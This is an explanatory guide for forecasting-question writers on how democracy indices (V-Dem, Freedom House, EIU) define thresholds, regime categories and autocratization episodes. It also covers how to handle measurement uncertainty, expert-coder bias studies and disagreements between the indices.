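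In a commentary for the 2026 report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators stand by the data but call some of the report's conclusions about global decline overstated. The report's headline is that democracy for the average person is back at its 1978 level, a figure that gives populous countries more weight. The four investigators prefer to weight countries equally, and on that basis the average LDI fell only from 0.374 in 2024 to 0.372 in 2025. Over the same period, 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. Both averages come from version 16, so a question about whether "V-Dem finds a global decline" could lead to a long argument even if it specifies the version.

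"Back to" headlines, which compare the present with an earlier year, are also especially sensitive to revision. The 2025 report gave 1985 as the comparable year. V-Dem has since re-estimated the 1970s and 1980s as well as the present, so some of the seven-year difference may not reflect events in 2025.

Errors in the report's text could determine how a question resolves. The 2026 edition says in one passage that V-Dem has classified India as an electoral democracy since 2017, but its table lists India as an electoral autocracy. It also gives the combined population of eight small democratizing countries, about 40 million people, as 0.005 per cent of the world total, when the correct share is about 0.5 per cent. Its tables give 2023 as the "episode start" for the United States, although according to a footnote the decline began in 2024 and 2023 is the year before the episode.

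A question should therefore name the dataset, the variable and the version. For the example above, the rule could read:

> The question resolves yes if the unrounded value of v2x_libdem for the United States is at least 0.05 lower for 2027 than for 2025, with both values taken from version 18 of V-Dem's Country-Year dataset. If V-Dem publishes a corrected version 18 (such as 18.1) by 30 June 2028, the corrected values apply. Later versions, the Democracy Report and press coverage do not count.

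## Thresholds, regime categories and autocratization episodes as yes-or-no triggers

A question can resolve yes when a country's democracy score falls by at least 0.05 or drops below a fixed value, when the country moves to a lower regime category, or when an autocratization episode begins. An episode is a run of years that V-Dem's rules classify as one continuous decline.

A question's answer can depend on which trigger it uses. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline "unprecedented"* lists both the United States and the United Kingdom as new autocratizing countries, but the two differ much more under the other three triggers.

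| Trigger, using version 16 | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| LDI below 0.60 for 2025 | Yes (0.57) | No (0.69) |
| LDI at least 0.10 lower than in 2024 | Yes (down 0.18) | No (down 0.06 at most) |
| Lower category than in 2024 | Yes | No |
| In an autocratization episode in 2025 | Yes, since 2024 | Yes, since 2021 |

The British figure in the second row is an upper limit. V-Dem puts the American decline at about three times the next largest, so no other country's score can have fallen by much more than 0.06 that year.

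### Fixed values and fixed falls

A fixed value is the easiest trigger to check, and it suits questions about how democratic a country is. It's a poor trigger for questions about decline, because the answer depends mostly on where the country starts. Italy, with an LDI of 0.64, could drop below 0.60 after a fairly small change, while Denmark, with 0.88, could lose a quarter of its score and still be above 0.60.

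A fixed fall solves that problem, but the question writer has to specify the unit. The University of Gothenburg reports that the American LDI fell by 24 per cent in a year, a drop of 0.18 points from the 2024 score of 0.75. As a share of the whole scale, the same fall is 18 per cent. Stating the threshold in index points avoids the ambiguity of "a fall of 20 per cent", which would resolve yes on the first measure and no on the second.

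A question with a one-year window catches coups and sudden power grabs, but would have missed the British decline, which took several years. A window of three to five years catches both, but the question takes longer to resolve.

Triggers that require a fixed fall also don't work for countries near the bottom of the scale. In version 16, 29 of 179 countries have an LDI of 0.09 or less, so their scores cannot fall by 0.10. China is one of them, with an LDI of 0.04 and an EDI of 0.07. If the Chinese leadership used AI to remove the last checks on its power, no trigger that requires a fall of 0.10 could detect it. The episode rule couldn't detect it either, and neither could the regime categories, since China is already in the lowest one.

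### V-Dem's four categories

V-Dem's regime categories come from Regimes of the World, a measure that Lührmann and colleagues published in 2018 and that appears in the dataset as v2x_regime. It combines two indices with several individual indicators that V-Dem's measurement model estimates on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Category | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Meets every condition for electoral democracy, has a liberal component above 0.8, and scores above 3 on each of three indicators: transparent and predictable laws, access to justice for men, and access to justice for women |
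| Electoral democracy | EDI above 0.5, and scores above 2 on whether elections are multiparty and on whether they are free and fair |
| Electoral autocracy | Fails at least one condition for electoral democracy, but holds multiparty elections for the executive and the legislature (a score above 1 on the multiparty indicator) |
| Closed autocracy | Holds no such elections for the executive, the legislature or both |

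These rules don't use the LDI, so you can't tell a country's category from its LDI. Canada is an electoral democracy with an LDI of 0.74, while Italy is a liberal democracy despite a lower LDI of 0.64. Canada's liberal component is 0.87, above the 0.8 threshold, so Canada must fall short on at least one of the three indicators for laws and justice.

For 2025, the 0.5 EDI cut-off alone would have sorted every country correctly, because the 87 countries with the highest EDI are exactly the 87 that V-Dem classifies as democracies. But four countries have a published EDI of 0.50, so a resolver working from the rounded figures cannot tell that Nigeria and Malaysia are democracies while Bosnia and Herzegovina and Zambia are autocracies.

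V-Dem also publishes a variant, v2x_regime_amb, that flags countries whose category would change if the relevant scores were at the upper or lower end of their credible intervals. Its scale runs from 0 to 9, where 6 is a clear electoral democracy, 7 is an electoral democracy that might be a liberal one, 8 is a liberal democracy that might be an electoral one, and 9 is a clear liberal democracy. In their report, Nord and colleagues mark ambiguous cases with a plus or minus sign. They count 13 democracies that might be autocracies and 8 autocracies that might be democracies, so the number of democracies in the world could be from 74 to 95.

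The United States dropped from liberal to electoral democracy in version 16, after more than 50 years in the liberal category. Its liberal component fell to 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold, which alone was enough for the reclassification. The election ratings were carried over from 2024 and did not affect the result.

A category change in one large country can also change aggregate figures substantially. According to Nord and colleagues, the share of people in Western Europe and North America living in liberal democracies fell from 82 per cent in 2024 to 42 per cent in 2025. Nearly all of that drop occurred because the United States was no longer classified as a liberal democracy.

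The United Kingdom is in the same category, with the same plus sign, for a different reason. Its liberal component is 0.90 and its EDI is 0.77, so like Canada it must miss one of the conditions on laws and justice. A question based only on whether a country is "a liberal democracy according to V-Dem" doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Four of V-Dem's principal investigators make a similar objection in their commentary on the report, calling the breakpoints arbitrary and noting that countries in the same category may be quite dissimilar.

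### The Freedom House and EIU categories

Freedom House sorts countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. It puts a country's political rights points into one of seven bands, does the same for civil liberties, and counts the two bands equally, so there is no single cut-off on the 100-point total.

| Band | Political rights (out of 40) | Civil liberties (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–40 | 53–60 |
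| 2 | 30–35 | 44–52 |
| 3 | 24–29 | 35–43 |
| 4 | 18–23 | 26–34 |
| 5 | 12–17 | 17–25 |
| 6 | 6–11 | 8–16 |
| 7 | 0–5 | 0–7 |

A country is Free if its two bands average 2.5 or less, Partly Free from 3 to 5, and Not Free from 5.5. So a country can have a better status than another with a higher total. A country with 30 points for political rights and 35 for civil liberties is Free on a total of 65, while one with 29 and 43 is Partly Free on a total of 72. A question that uses "below 70" to mean "no longer Free" will sometimes resolve wrongly.

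Freedom House keeps a separate list of electoral democracies. To be on it, a country needs at least 7 of the 12 points for its electoral process, 20 points for political rights and 30 for civil liberties. V-Dem defines "electoral democracy" differently, so a forecasting question that uses the term needs to name the publisher.

The EIU's four regime types depend only on the overall score. Full democracies score above 8, flawed democracies above 6 and up to 8, hybrid regimes above 4 and up to 6, and authoritarian regimes 4 or less.

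The American decline in 2025 did not change the country's category at either Freedom House or the EIU. Freedom House still rated the United States Free, because it scored 81 and no country with more than 77 points can be Partly Free. The EIU still rated it a flawed democracy, with a score of 7.65, far from either boundary. These categories are so wide that, for most countries, a question about a category change within two or three years is mainly a question about whether something drastic will happen.

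### How V-Dem identifies an episode

V-Dem's episode rules come from *Episodes of Regime Transformation*, a 2024 article by Maerz and colleagues. They use the EDI, even though V-Dem's annual report then shows the size of each decline on the LDI. With the article's default settings, the procedure for autocratization has four steps:

1. Find a year in which the EDI falls by more than 0.01. This opens a potential episode, and the year before it becomes the baseline.
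2. Keep adding up the changes in the following years. Small rises and pauses do not interrupt the count.
3. Stop when the EDI rises by 0.03 in a single year, when it has gradually risen by 0.1, or when five years have passed without another fall of more than 0.01. The episode then ends in the last year of decline.
4. If the total fall is more than 0.1, count it as an episode and date it from the first year of decline. If it is smaller, treat it as fluctuation.

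Nord and colleagues also use two marks below the full threshold. A country whose score has fallen by 0.05 is a "near miss", and one whose score has fallen by 0.075 goes on a Watchlist.

Here is how the rules treat an invented country:

| Year | EDI | Change in the year | Change since 2024 | Status when the score comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.80 | – | – | Baseline |
| 2025 | 0.78 | −0.02 | −0.02 | None |
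| 2026 | 0.74 | −0.04 | −0.06 | Near miss |
| 2027 | 0.74 | 0 | −0.06 | Near miss |
| 2028 | 0.72 | −0.02 | −0.08 | Watchlist |
| 2029 | 0.68 | −0.04 | −0.12 | Episode since 2025 |

Suppose a question asks whether an autocratization episode began in this country in 2025. It would resolve no under every release up to March 2029, but yes under the March 2030 release, which adds the score for 2029. Nothing about 2025 has changed, but because of the later fall in the score, an episode is now dated as starting in 2025.

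If the EDI had instead risen from 0.72 to 0.76 in 2029, the rise of 0.04 would have closed the potential episode at a total decline of 0.08. That decline would not have counted as an episode, and any later decline would have started a new count.

An onset can also disappear after V-Dem has listed it. If the March 2031 release shows no further change for 2030, but V-Dem re-estimates both 2024 and 2025 at 0.77, the decline starts in 2026 and totals only 0.09, so the country goes back to the Watchlist. Something similar happened to Sierra Leone and Sudan between versions 15 and 16.

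The end conditions are harder to apply by hand. Nord and colleagues mention small adjustments to the method in 2026, and at least two of their cases don't obviously fit the default settings. They date the end of the declines in Bangladesh and Tanzania to 2021 and attribute it to several years of stability, yet both countries declined again in 2025, before five stable years had passed. An undocumented rise or the adjustments might explain this. Either way, a resolver should use V-Dem's published list or run its public code for the relevant release.

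### Asking about an episode

These rules make "Will an episode begin in 2027?" a bad question. An episode beginning that year would appear in the first release that covers 2027 only if the EDI fell by more than 0.1 in one year. The American EDI fell by about that much in 2025, and according to V-Dem, only 163 country-years since 1789 (0.64 per cent) show a larger fall. None of the 44 episodes in the 2026 report began in 2025.

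The ten countries that joined the list in that report show how long the delay can be. The decline began in 2024 in the United States and Kuwait, 2021 in the United Kingdom, 2016 in Cambodia and 2013 in Croatia. The median gap between the first year of decline and 2025 is two and a half years. Revised scores may explain part of the delay, but most forecasters would not expect a gap as long as Croatia's 12 years.

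A better version of the question is whether V-Dem will list the country as being in an episode as of 2027, in the release that first covers 2027. The Watchlist is a useful starting point but far from complete. Of the ten new countries, four had been on the previous Watchlist and two had been near misses, but the United States and the United Kingdom had been neither.

The British case also shows how gradual a decline can be and still count as an episode. The EDI must fall by more than 0.1 in total, but over five years that can mean an average of little more than 0.02 a year. Nord and colleagues attribute most of the British decline to freedom of expression and the media, which they put at the lowest level in decades. That may well be a serious change, but the United Kingdom is not labelled for either the EDI or the LDI in the principal investigators' charts of countries with strong changes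 between 2015 and 2025, while the United States is labelled for both.

Question writers should be especially careful with the end of an episode, because it does not imply recovery. Russia and Türkiye left the list of autocratizing countries after their governments had established stable autocracies. Of the 11 countries that left it in 2026, Nord and colleagues consider only four good news. A question about entrenchment that resolves no when a country "stops autocratizing" could therefore resolve no because the ruler has become entrenched.

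In the episode data, a "democratic breakdown" requires a country to become an autocracy and then hold its first national election as one. V-Dem reclassified Zambia as an electoral autocracy in 2025, but the episode data do not yet record this as a breakdown.

### The chance that the true score is below the line

A score just below a threshold is weak evidence that the country is really below it. V-Dem's published interval makes it possible to estimate how weak. If the uncertainty has roughly a normal distribution, half the width of the 68 per cent interval is about one standard deviation. The chance that the true score is below a threshold T is then

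P(true score < T) = Φ((T − score) / SD)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, available in any spreadsheet.

V-Dem's report gives a standard deviation of 0.054 for the American LDI score of 0.57. Assuming a normal distribution, the probability that the underlying level is below 0.60 is Φ(0.56), or about 71 per cent, and the probability that it is below 0.50 is about 10 per cent. A question that resolved yes because the score was below 0.60 would therefore have had a 29 per cent chance of being wrong about the underlying level, even if V-Dem's model is right.

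The same calculation works for the reclassification. The liberal component for the United States is 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.06, so there is about an 80 per cent chance that the true value is below 0.8. The remaining chance of about 20 per cent that the country still met this condition in 2025 explains the plus sign. For the United Kingdom, the chance that the true value is below 0.8 is about 0.1 per cent.

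| Distance of the score below the threshold | Chance that the true score is below it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 SD | 69% |
| 1 SD | 84% |
| 1.65 SD | 95% |
| 2 SD | 98% |

These percentages are probably too extreme, because the interval leaves out errors that all of a country's experts share. The normal approximation is also less reliable near 0 and 1. When a category has several conditions, the chance of meeting all of them can be much lower than the chance of meeting any single one.

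A fall is measured from two uncertain scores. If each has a standard deviation of 0.054 and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.076. An observed fall of exactly 0.10 then leaves about a 9 per cent chance that there was no fall. But many of the same experts rate both years, so their errors partly cancel out and the estimate of the change is likely to be somewhat more precise.

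### When to require a margin or a second year

A question about the published number needs neither. "Will V-Dem's LDI for the United States be below 0.50 for 2027?" has a clear answer even if the score is uncertain, and forecasters can account for the noise. A margin matters when the title is about the country itself, such as "Will the United States cease to be a liberal democracy?", or when someone plans to act on the answer.

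The margin should depend on the country's own uncertainty. Standard deviations for the LDI range from under 0.01 for the most repressive countries to about 0.06 in the middle of the scale, so a fixed margin of 0.05 would be too strict for Belarus and too loose for Ghana. It's simpler to require the upper end of the published interval to be below the threshold, which gives at least 84 per cent confidence that the true score is below it. The United States would fail this test at a threshold of 0.60, since its interval reaches 0.62.

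V-Dem's report already has a usable standard for falls. Nord and colleagues count a ten-year change in an index as substantial and significant if it is at least 0.05 and the intervals for the start and end years do not overlap. For most democracies, the second condition is harder to meet because their intervals only separate after a change of about 0.10. The 0.05 minimum matters more for very repressive countries, whose intervals are narrow.

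Requiring the result to hold for a second year filters out brief shocks, such as a state of emergency that ends after a few months, and gives experts time to learn what happened. It's much less effective against measurement error, since largely the same experts rate both years and may repeat the same mistake. A margin is therefore more important than a second year when a score is near a boundary, though a question about lasting change may need both. Requiring a second year also delays resolution by at least twelve months and leads to fewer yes resolutions for declines that are real but small.

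For the United States, the second year should also include fresh election ratings. Staffan Lindberg, who led the report, told the University of Gothenburg that the country will fall further if the election indicators decline after the 2026 midterms. A rule with a margin and a second year could read:

> The question resolves yes if v2x_regime_amb for the United States is 6 or lower for both 2027 and 2028, with both values taken from the first release of V-Dem's Country-Year dataset that covers 2028.

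This rule requires the country to be clearly outside the liberal category for two years in a single version of the data. The value for 2025 is 7, so the rule would not count the reclassification in version 16.

Even two years is a short time. Mauritius became an electoral autocracy in 2023, voted out its government in 2024, and was a democracy again in 2025. A question with a two-year rule could have resolved yes for Mauritius just as voters were showing that they could still reverse the change.

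## Testing whether expert coders are biased

V-Dem's credible intervals don't account for errors that all of a country's experts share. If experts everywhere have become more pessimistic about democracy, scores could fall even in countries where nothing has changed, and a question about democratic decline could resolve yes as a result. In 2024 the journal *PS: Political Science & Politics* ran a special issue on this possibility, and V-Dem researchers followed it with an experiment on their own experts.

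### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example | What the measurement model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Constant severity | An expert always rates a little lower than colleagues would | Removes most of it by estimating the expert's personal cut-offs |
| Political leaning | An expert is too harsh on governments of a disliked party | Reduces it if the country's other experts disagree |
| Drifting standards | Conduct that earned a 3 in 2005 earns a 2 in 2025 | Reduces it if only a few experts drift |
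| Shared pessimism | Years of bad news lead every expert to see a decline | Nothing |

If all five experts on a country move from 3 to 2 together, the measurement model treats the move as a change in the country, because there is no disagreement between experts to suggest otherwise. The model also assumes that each expert's standards stay constant over time. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, who are members of the V-Dem project, defend its data in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, but they concede that the model probably couldn't correct for experts who all become stricter at the same time.

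A political leaning can go undetected in the same way. If four out of five experts share a leaning, the model may even give less weight to the fifth.

The political scientists Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, describe the problem with a simple model in which every expert receives the same shock to their information, such as more news coverage of democratic decline:

change in score = true change + change in shared bias

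A constant bias cancels out when a question asks about decline. But if the bias grows from −0.02 to −0.07 over ten years, it adds a false decline of 0.05, which is enough to meet some of the thresholds question writers use.

### What countable facts show

To test for global democratic decline, Little and Meng used facts that require little judgement to establish, most of them about elections. Ruling parties lost elections about as often in the years up to 2020 as in the late 1990s, and winners' vote and seat shares had, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times. They made a serious attempt to evade it in 60 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over time. Governments had jailed more journalists since about 2000, but the number of journalists murdered had fallen since about 2008.

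Little and Meng combined twelve indicators into an index, which was almost as high in 2020 as it had ever been, while the average V-Dem and Freedom House scores had declined modestly. They think expert bias probably explains at least part of the difference. The other explanation is that leaders have switched to subtler methods that such indicators miss. Little and Meng argue that if this were so, those leaders should be winning more elections, and they aren't. But they acknowledge that leaders who have become less popular might need more manipulation just to win as often as before.

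They conclude that the evidence does not justify claims of massive global decline. They do not claim that no decline has happened, and they accept that democracy has eroded in countries such as Hungary and Venezuela.

Knutsen and colleagues reply that most of these indicators set a low bar. A government can intimidate the press and still hold multiparty elections with an unremarkable result. They also point out that counting involves judgement. In one of the election datasets that Little and Meng use, two coders working on the same cases agreed 83 per cent of the time on average. In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, the philosopher Crasnow (2025) also objects to the idea of objectivity behind the comparison, and argues that an idea of objectivity based on coherence suits concepts like democracy better.

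The V-Dem researchers also ran several indirect tests for pessimism:

- A shared bias should lower scores fairly evenly across countries. Between 2012 and 2022, however, the EDI clearly fell in 32 countries and clearly rose in 11, while more than 100 showed no significant change.
- It should also affect most indicators. In countries with a clear decline, ratings of censorship and freedom of expression fell much more often than ratings of election management or vote buying.
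- Experts who become more pessimistic should go back and lower their old ratings. Fewer than 1.4 per cent changed their scores for any variable, and those who did showed no consistent tilt towards pessimism.
- Experts should favour countries that match their own ideology. An earlier study of V-Dem's corruption ratings found no sign of this.

The first test is fairly strong evidence against a uniform bias, though it wouldn't detect a bias that grows wherever the news is bad. The second is weaker because questions about free expression are among the hardest to check against facts, so bias could affect coders' answers to them the most.

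The third test has a bigger problem. An expert who becomes stricter creates a false decline only if they leave their old ratings unchanged instead of lowering them all to match, and an expert who does that would pass the test.

Little and Meng welcome these tests in their closing article for the special issue, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, but note that none of them directly examines a bias that changes over time.

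### Predicting scores from facts

A third group, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, tried to estimate what the scores would have been if experts' standards had never changed. For *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, they collected 26 observable indicators, such as the seat shares of the largest parties and whether power had changed hands. Using only data from before 2000, when few people were talking about backsliding, they trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict democracy scores from these indicators. They then applied it to 2000–2022. Any trend in the predictions has to come from the indicators, since the model uses no expert ratings from those years.

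| Average of 167 countries, scale 0 to 1 | 2006 | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's EDI, published | 0.521 | 0.531 | 0.521 | 0.494 |
| V-Dem's EDI, predicted | 0.523 | 0.533 | 0.553 | 0.542 |
| Freedom House, published | 0.584 | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.526 |
| Freedom House, predicted | 0.614 | 0.633 | 0.652 | 0.641 |

V-Dem's published average and the predicted one are almost identical until 2012. The published average then falls by 0.037 over ten years, while the predicted one rises until 2017 and declines only slightly afterwards. Weitzel and colleagues see evidence of a real but small downturn that started later than it does in V-Dem's scores. Little and Meng object that this downturn is well within the margin of error.

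The gap between the two series reflects more than expert bias. Hungary is one of the countries where the predicted scores are higher than those from V-Dem's experts, yet even Little and Meng count it as a case of real decline. Part of the gap there probably comes from things that the experts noticed and the 26 indicators don't capture. The predictions also lag behind events, because most of the indicators change only when a country holds an election.

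Freedom House's published average for 2022 is 0.115 below the prediction, a gap more than twice V-Dem's. Weitzel and colleagues suspect that a change of method explains this. Around its 2006 edition, Freedom House reworded several questions and went from 14 analysts to 23, and by the 2023 report it had 128. Weitzel and colleagues conclude that Freedom House's scores are probably not reliable for measuring change over time. This is a good reason not to write a question that compares a Freedom House score with one from fifteen years earlier. Comparing two consecutive editions is much safer.

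### Experts on American politics

For a question about one country, pessimism among experts worldwide may matter less than the views shared by that country's experts. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, regularly surveys the public and political scientists at American universities. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues used these surveys to check whether V-Dem attracts unusually pessimistic people.

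Two surveys found no sign that experts are biased toward pessimism about democracy. In mid-2023, 544 political scientists answered questions about V-Dem. Of these, 44 had coded for the project and another 16 had been invited but had not taken part. Each respondent rated democracy in the United States and some of twelve other countries from 0 to 100. Those whom V-Dem had invited gave higher average ratings than the rest to every country except Turkey. Those who had coded for V-Dem, or would be willing to, gave higher average ratings to all 13 countries than those who would not. In an earlier survey, experts who often tweeted about American democracy rated it 66, and those who didn't use Twitter rated it 65. The experts were also consistently about 10 points more positive about American democracy than the public.

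Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons can't detect a mood that the whole profession shares. Too few of the V-Dem coders in the survey had rated their own country of expertise to allow a direct check of their coding.

Their results on partisanship are less reassuring. Across 30 democratic principles, such as whether courts can limit the executive, the experts' assessments correlated at about 0.8 with those of Democratic voters. The correlation with Republican voters was moderate at first, dropped sharply from autumn 2019, and partly recovered after the 2022 midterms. The data don't show whether the experts lean Democratic or Democratic voters judged these principles more accurately.

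The survey data end in mid-2023, so they don't cover how experts judged 2025, when V-Dem's LDI for the United States fell by 0.18. The scores in version 16 allow two rough checks. First, the average LDI across all countries fell by only 0.002 in 2025, so growing pessimism among experts worldwide can't explain the American drop. Second, if experts mainly marked down Republican presidents, the US score should have recovered under Joe Biden, but it regained only 0.02 of the 0.12 it lost during Donald Trump's first term. This counts against simple partisanship, but it doesn't rule out that experts on the United States overreacted to the events of 2025.

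### The question-order experiment

The most direct test of global pessimism so far is an experiment by Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. They added a short voluntary survey to V-Dem's 2024 coding round, and 334 experts completed it, about 20 per cent of the 1,681 who were eligible. It asked for overall impressions on four topics:

1. how democracy around the world had changed over the past decade
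2. how democracy in the expert's main country had changed
3. how restaurant quality in that country had changed
4. how democracy around the world would change over the next decade

The researchers randomly assigned the experts to one of four question orders for the whole survey: 1-2-3-4, 1-3-2-4, 2-3-1-4 or 3-2-1-4. In the first two, experts had to think about global democracy before they answered questions about their own country. Since 88 per cent believed that global democracy had declined, this should have made them pessimistic. If global pessimism affects judgements about single countries, these experts should have rated their own country's trend lower than the others did.

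The restaurant question tested whether the pessimism would extend to something unrelated to politics. The researchers converted the five answer options to a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement).

| Average answer | Own country first | Global democracy first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy in own country | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
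| Restaurants in own country | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The reminder about global democracy made experts significantly more pessimistic about restaurants, but it had no statistically significant effect on their view of democracy. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep a general mood from affecting judgements in their own field.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the data. The difference for democracy is in the direction Little and Meng's argument predicts, and its interval includes falls of up to 0.11. The difference between the two effects was not significant either (0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.12), so the experiment doesn't show that experts are more resistant on democracy than on restaurants. The sample was also too small to detect modest effects reliably. The researchers calculated that it gave them an 87 per cent chance of detecting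 a true difference of 0.10, but only a 34 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.05.

The main problem is that the order of questions can only remind experts of what they already believe, and a larger sample would not solve this. Both groups had read the same news about democratic decline for years. If that news had already made all of them too pessimistic about their own countries, the two groups would still have given similar answers. The researchers mention that their prime may have been weak.

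Relying on volunteers adds some uncertainty. The participants were no more likely than other V-Dem experts to cover a declining country, and they had reported similar trends in their coding, but they may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't check. The survey also asked for immediate impressions. V-Dem's real questions are more specific and define each possible answer, so mood may affect the responses less.

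Marquardt and colleagues therefore also compared the survey answers with the experts' V-Dem ratings. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world had recorded somewhat larger declines in their own country between 2012 and 2023, but their view of their own country's trend predicted their ratings better. In a simulation for the indicators behind the LDI, the median predicted change was −0.03 with experts as pessimistic as the real ones and +0.04 with experts who were optimistic to the same degree. A change of 1 would be a move across an indicator's whole scale. The researchers say pessimism played a minor role at most.

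They are right about a single country with a large decline, but less clearly right about the world average, because the average change in these ratings was itself only −0.03. If the whole correlation were causal, neutral experts might have recorded almost no average decline. But the correlation may not be causal at all, since seeing their own country decline could easily make experts gloomier about the world.

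### Language models as coders

A language model is one possible replacement for experts whose standards drift. One fixed version could rate every year since 1900 under the same instructions, and anyone with access to it could repeat the ratings.

An AI model might share the experts' pessimism, because its training text includes the same news and scholarship that may have influenced them. Five runs of the model wouldn't be five independent opinions, so close agreement between them would be weak evidence of accuracy. If the developer replaced the model halfway through a series, the rating standards could change abruptly. A rating from an AI company's own model would also be hard to defend in a question about whether such companies have gained too much power.

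Models are better suited to finding and sorting facts that a person can check, such as court orders and how the government responded to each. Little and Meng recommend more work of this kind, including text analysis that measures how much criticism of the government appears in the media.

### Pairing a score with facts

Bias is a bigger concern for questions about small changes than for questions about large ones. A shared bias of a few hundredths over a decade could decide a question about the world average or a fall of 0.05 in one country, but it could not produce a fall of 0.18 in a single year.

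If expert bias might affect the outcome, question writers can base the criteria on the country's change minus the median change across all countries in the same release. This removes bias that affects all countries equally, but not bias specific to one country's experts. To look for the second kind, a resolver can check in V-Dem's coder-level file whether the experts who rated both years lowered their ratings.

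The most useful protection is to require a countable event as well as a lower score. For example:

> The question resolves yes if two conditions are both met. First, v2x_libdem must be at least 0.10 lower for 2028 than for 2026, with both values taken from the first release of V-Dem's Country-Year dataset that covers 2028. Second, Reuters or the Associated Press must report that the national government did at least one of the following in 2027 or 2028: missed a compliance deadline set by the country's highest court, postponed a national election beyond its legal date, banned a party with seats in the national legislature, or kept a chief executive in office beyond a term limit in force on 1 January 2027.

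Under this rule, a question cannot resolve yes just because the experts' mood has changed. The events should match the kind of decline the question is about. For press freedom, the question writer could use the number of jailed journalists recorded by the Committee to Protect Journalists, a non-profit. The committee keeps adding cases as it learns of them, so the criteria need to state the date on which the figure will be read.

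However, the rule will miss some real declines. A government that slowly takes control of the media through friendly owners might do none of the four things on the list. If that scenario is the main concern, it's better to ask about the score and the events in separate questions. Forecasters can then estimate the probability that the score will fall without any of the events, which is when subtle decline and expert pessimism are hardest to tell apart.

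## Setting a rule for when the indices disagree

A question writer who doesn't want to depend on one group of experts can name several indices. The resolution criteria then need a rule for disagreements, because the indices often differ on how much a country has changed and sometimes on whether it has changed at all.

### The same year in three indices

| United States, 2025 | V-Dem's LDI (0 to 1) | Freedom House (0 to 100) | EIU (0 to 10) |
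|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.57 | 81 | 7.65 |
| Change from 2024 | −0.18 | −3 | −0.20 |
| Category | Electoral democracy (liberal in 2024) | Free | Flawed democracy |
| Rank | 51st, from 20th | – | 34th, from 28th |
| Published | March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 |

All three publishers report a decline in the United States, but they disagree on how unusual it is. In V-Dem's data, it was by far the largest decline of the year. Freedom House lists the United States, Bulgaria and Italy as the countries rated Free with the largest declines. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) shows larger declines in India, Georgia, Pakistan and Nepal than in the United States.

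Publication dates also matter, because a combined rule may have to wait for the slowest source. Dawn's *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index* (2026), a newspaper report, dates Freedom House's release to 18 March, and EIU published on 7 April. Both had published in February the year before, so a 31 March deadline that would have worked in 2025 would have been too early for EIU's index in 2026.

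The indices disagree more sharply about Canada. V-Dem gives it an LDI of 0.74 for both 2024 and 2025 and classifies it as an electoral democracy. The EIU raised Canada's score by 0.40, twice as much as it lowered the United States' score. Canada's new score of 9.08 is well inside the EIU's "full democracy" category, and its rank rose from 14th to 9th.

### Four causes of disagreement

The indices disagree on Canada mainly because they measure different concepts of democracy. The EIU attributes the rise in Canada's score partly to greater confidence in government, Mark Carney's approval ratings, and Canadians' sense of control over their own lives. V-Dem's LDI doesn't measure any of these. The EIU also raised Denmark's score after what it calls a rally-round-the-flag effect during the dispute over Greenland. Public confidence in a popular leader can therefore offset a loss of checks and balances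 in the EIU's score, just as high turnout can.

For the United States, much of the difference between the indices comes from how they weight their components. The EIU argues that the courts limited the decline in its score to 0.2. V-Dem's experts largely agree about the courts. Nord and colleagues report that the index of judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84, while the index of legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61. The legislative index makes up a third of the liberal component and accounts for more than half of that component's decline.

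Freedom House also noted legislative dysfunction and executive dominance, but these affect only a few of its 25 questions. *Freedom in the World 2026* gives the United States 32 points for political rights and 49 for civil liberties, down from 34 and 50 in *Freedom in the World 2025*.

The EIU's score for the functioning of government fell from 6.43 to 5.71, which accounts for 0.14 of the 0.20 fall in the overall score. Those two scores are almost exactly 9/14 and 8/14 of the scale. The arithmetic alone suggests a loss of one point in a category with 14 indicators.

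The indices disagree about the world as a whole largely because they cover different periods. The EIU's main finding is that democracy has stabilised, with almost 75 per cent of countries holding steady or improving in 2025. V-Dem lists 44 countries as autocratizing, which looks much gloomier, but most of those declines began years earlier. V-Dem's data for 2025 alone show hardly any significant changes, which is much closer to the EIU's finding.

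Rating error is the most likely explanation when the differences are small. V-Dem's LDI fell from 0.69 to 0.64 for Italy and from 0.75 to 0.69 for the United Kingdom. In the EIU's index, at most one of them declined, because only two of 21 western European countries did and one was Sweden. V-Dem's standard deviation for each country is 0.054, about as large as the falls. Rating error is a less likely explanation for the much larger American fall.

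Combining indices helps with rating errors, since the other publishers can outvote one that makes a mistake, but it doesn't resolve differences in what the indices measure. If Freedom House and the EIU outvote V-Dem on whether a legislature still checks a president, the result depends on two indices that give legislative checks less weight.

### Why yearly changes agree less than levels

Pew Research Center published the American scores side by side for 2005 to 2025, with a few gaps for the EIU. The correlations in this table are calculated from those rounded figures.

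| Pair of indices, United States | Levels | Yearly changes | Yearly changes without 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House and V-Dem | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Freedom House and EIU | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| V-Dem and EIU | 0.82 | 0.66 | −0.23 |

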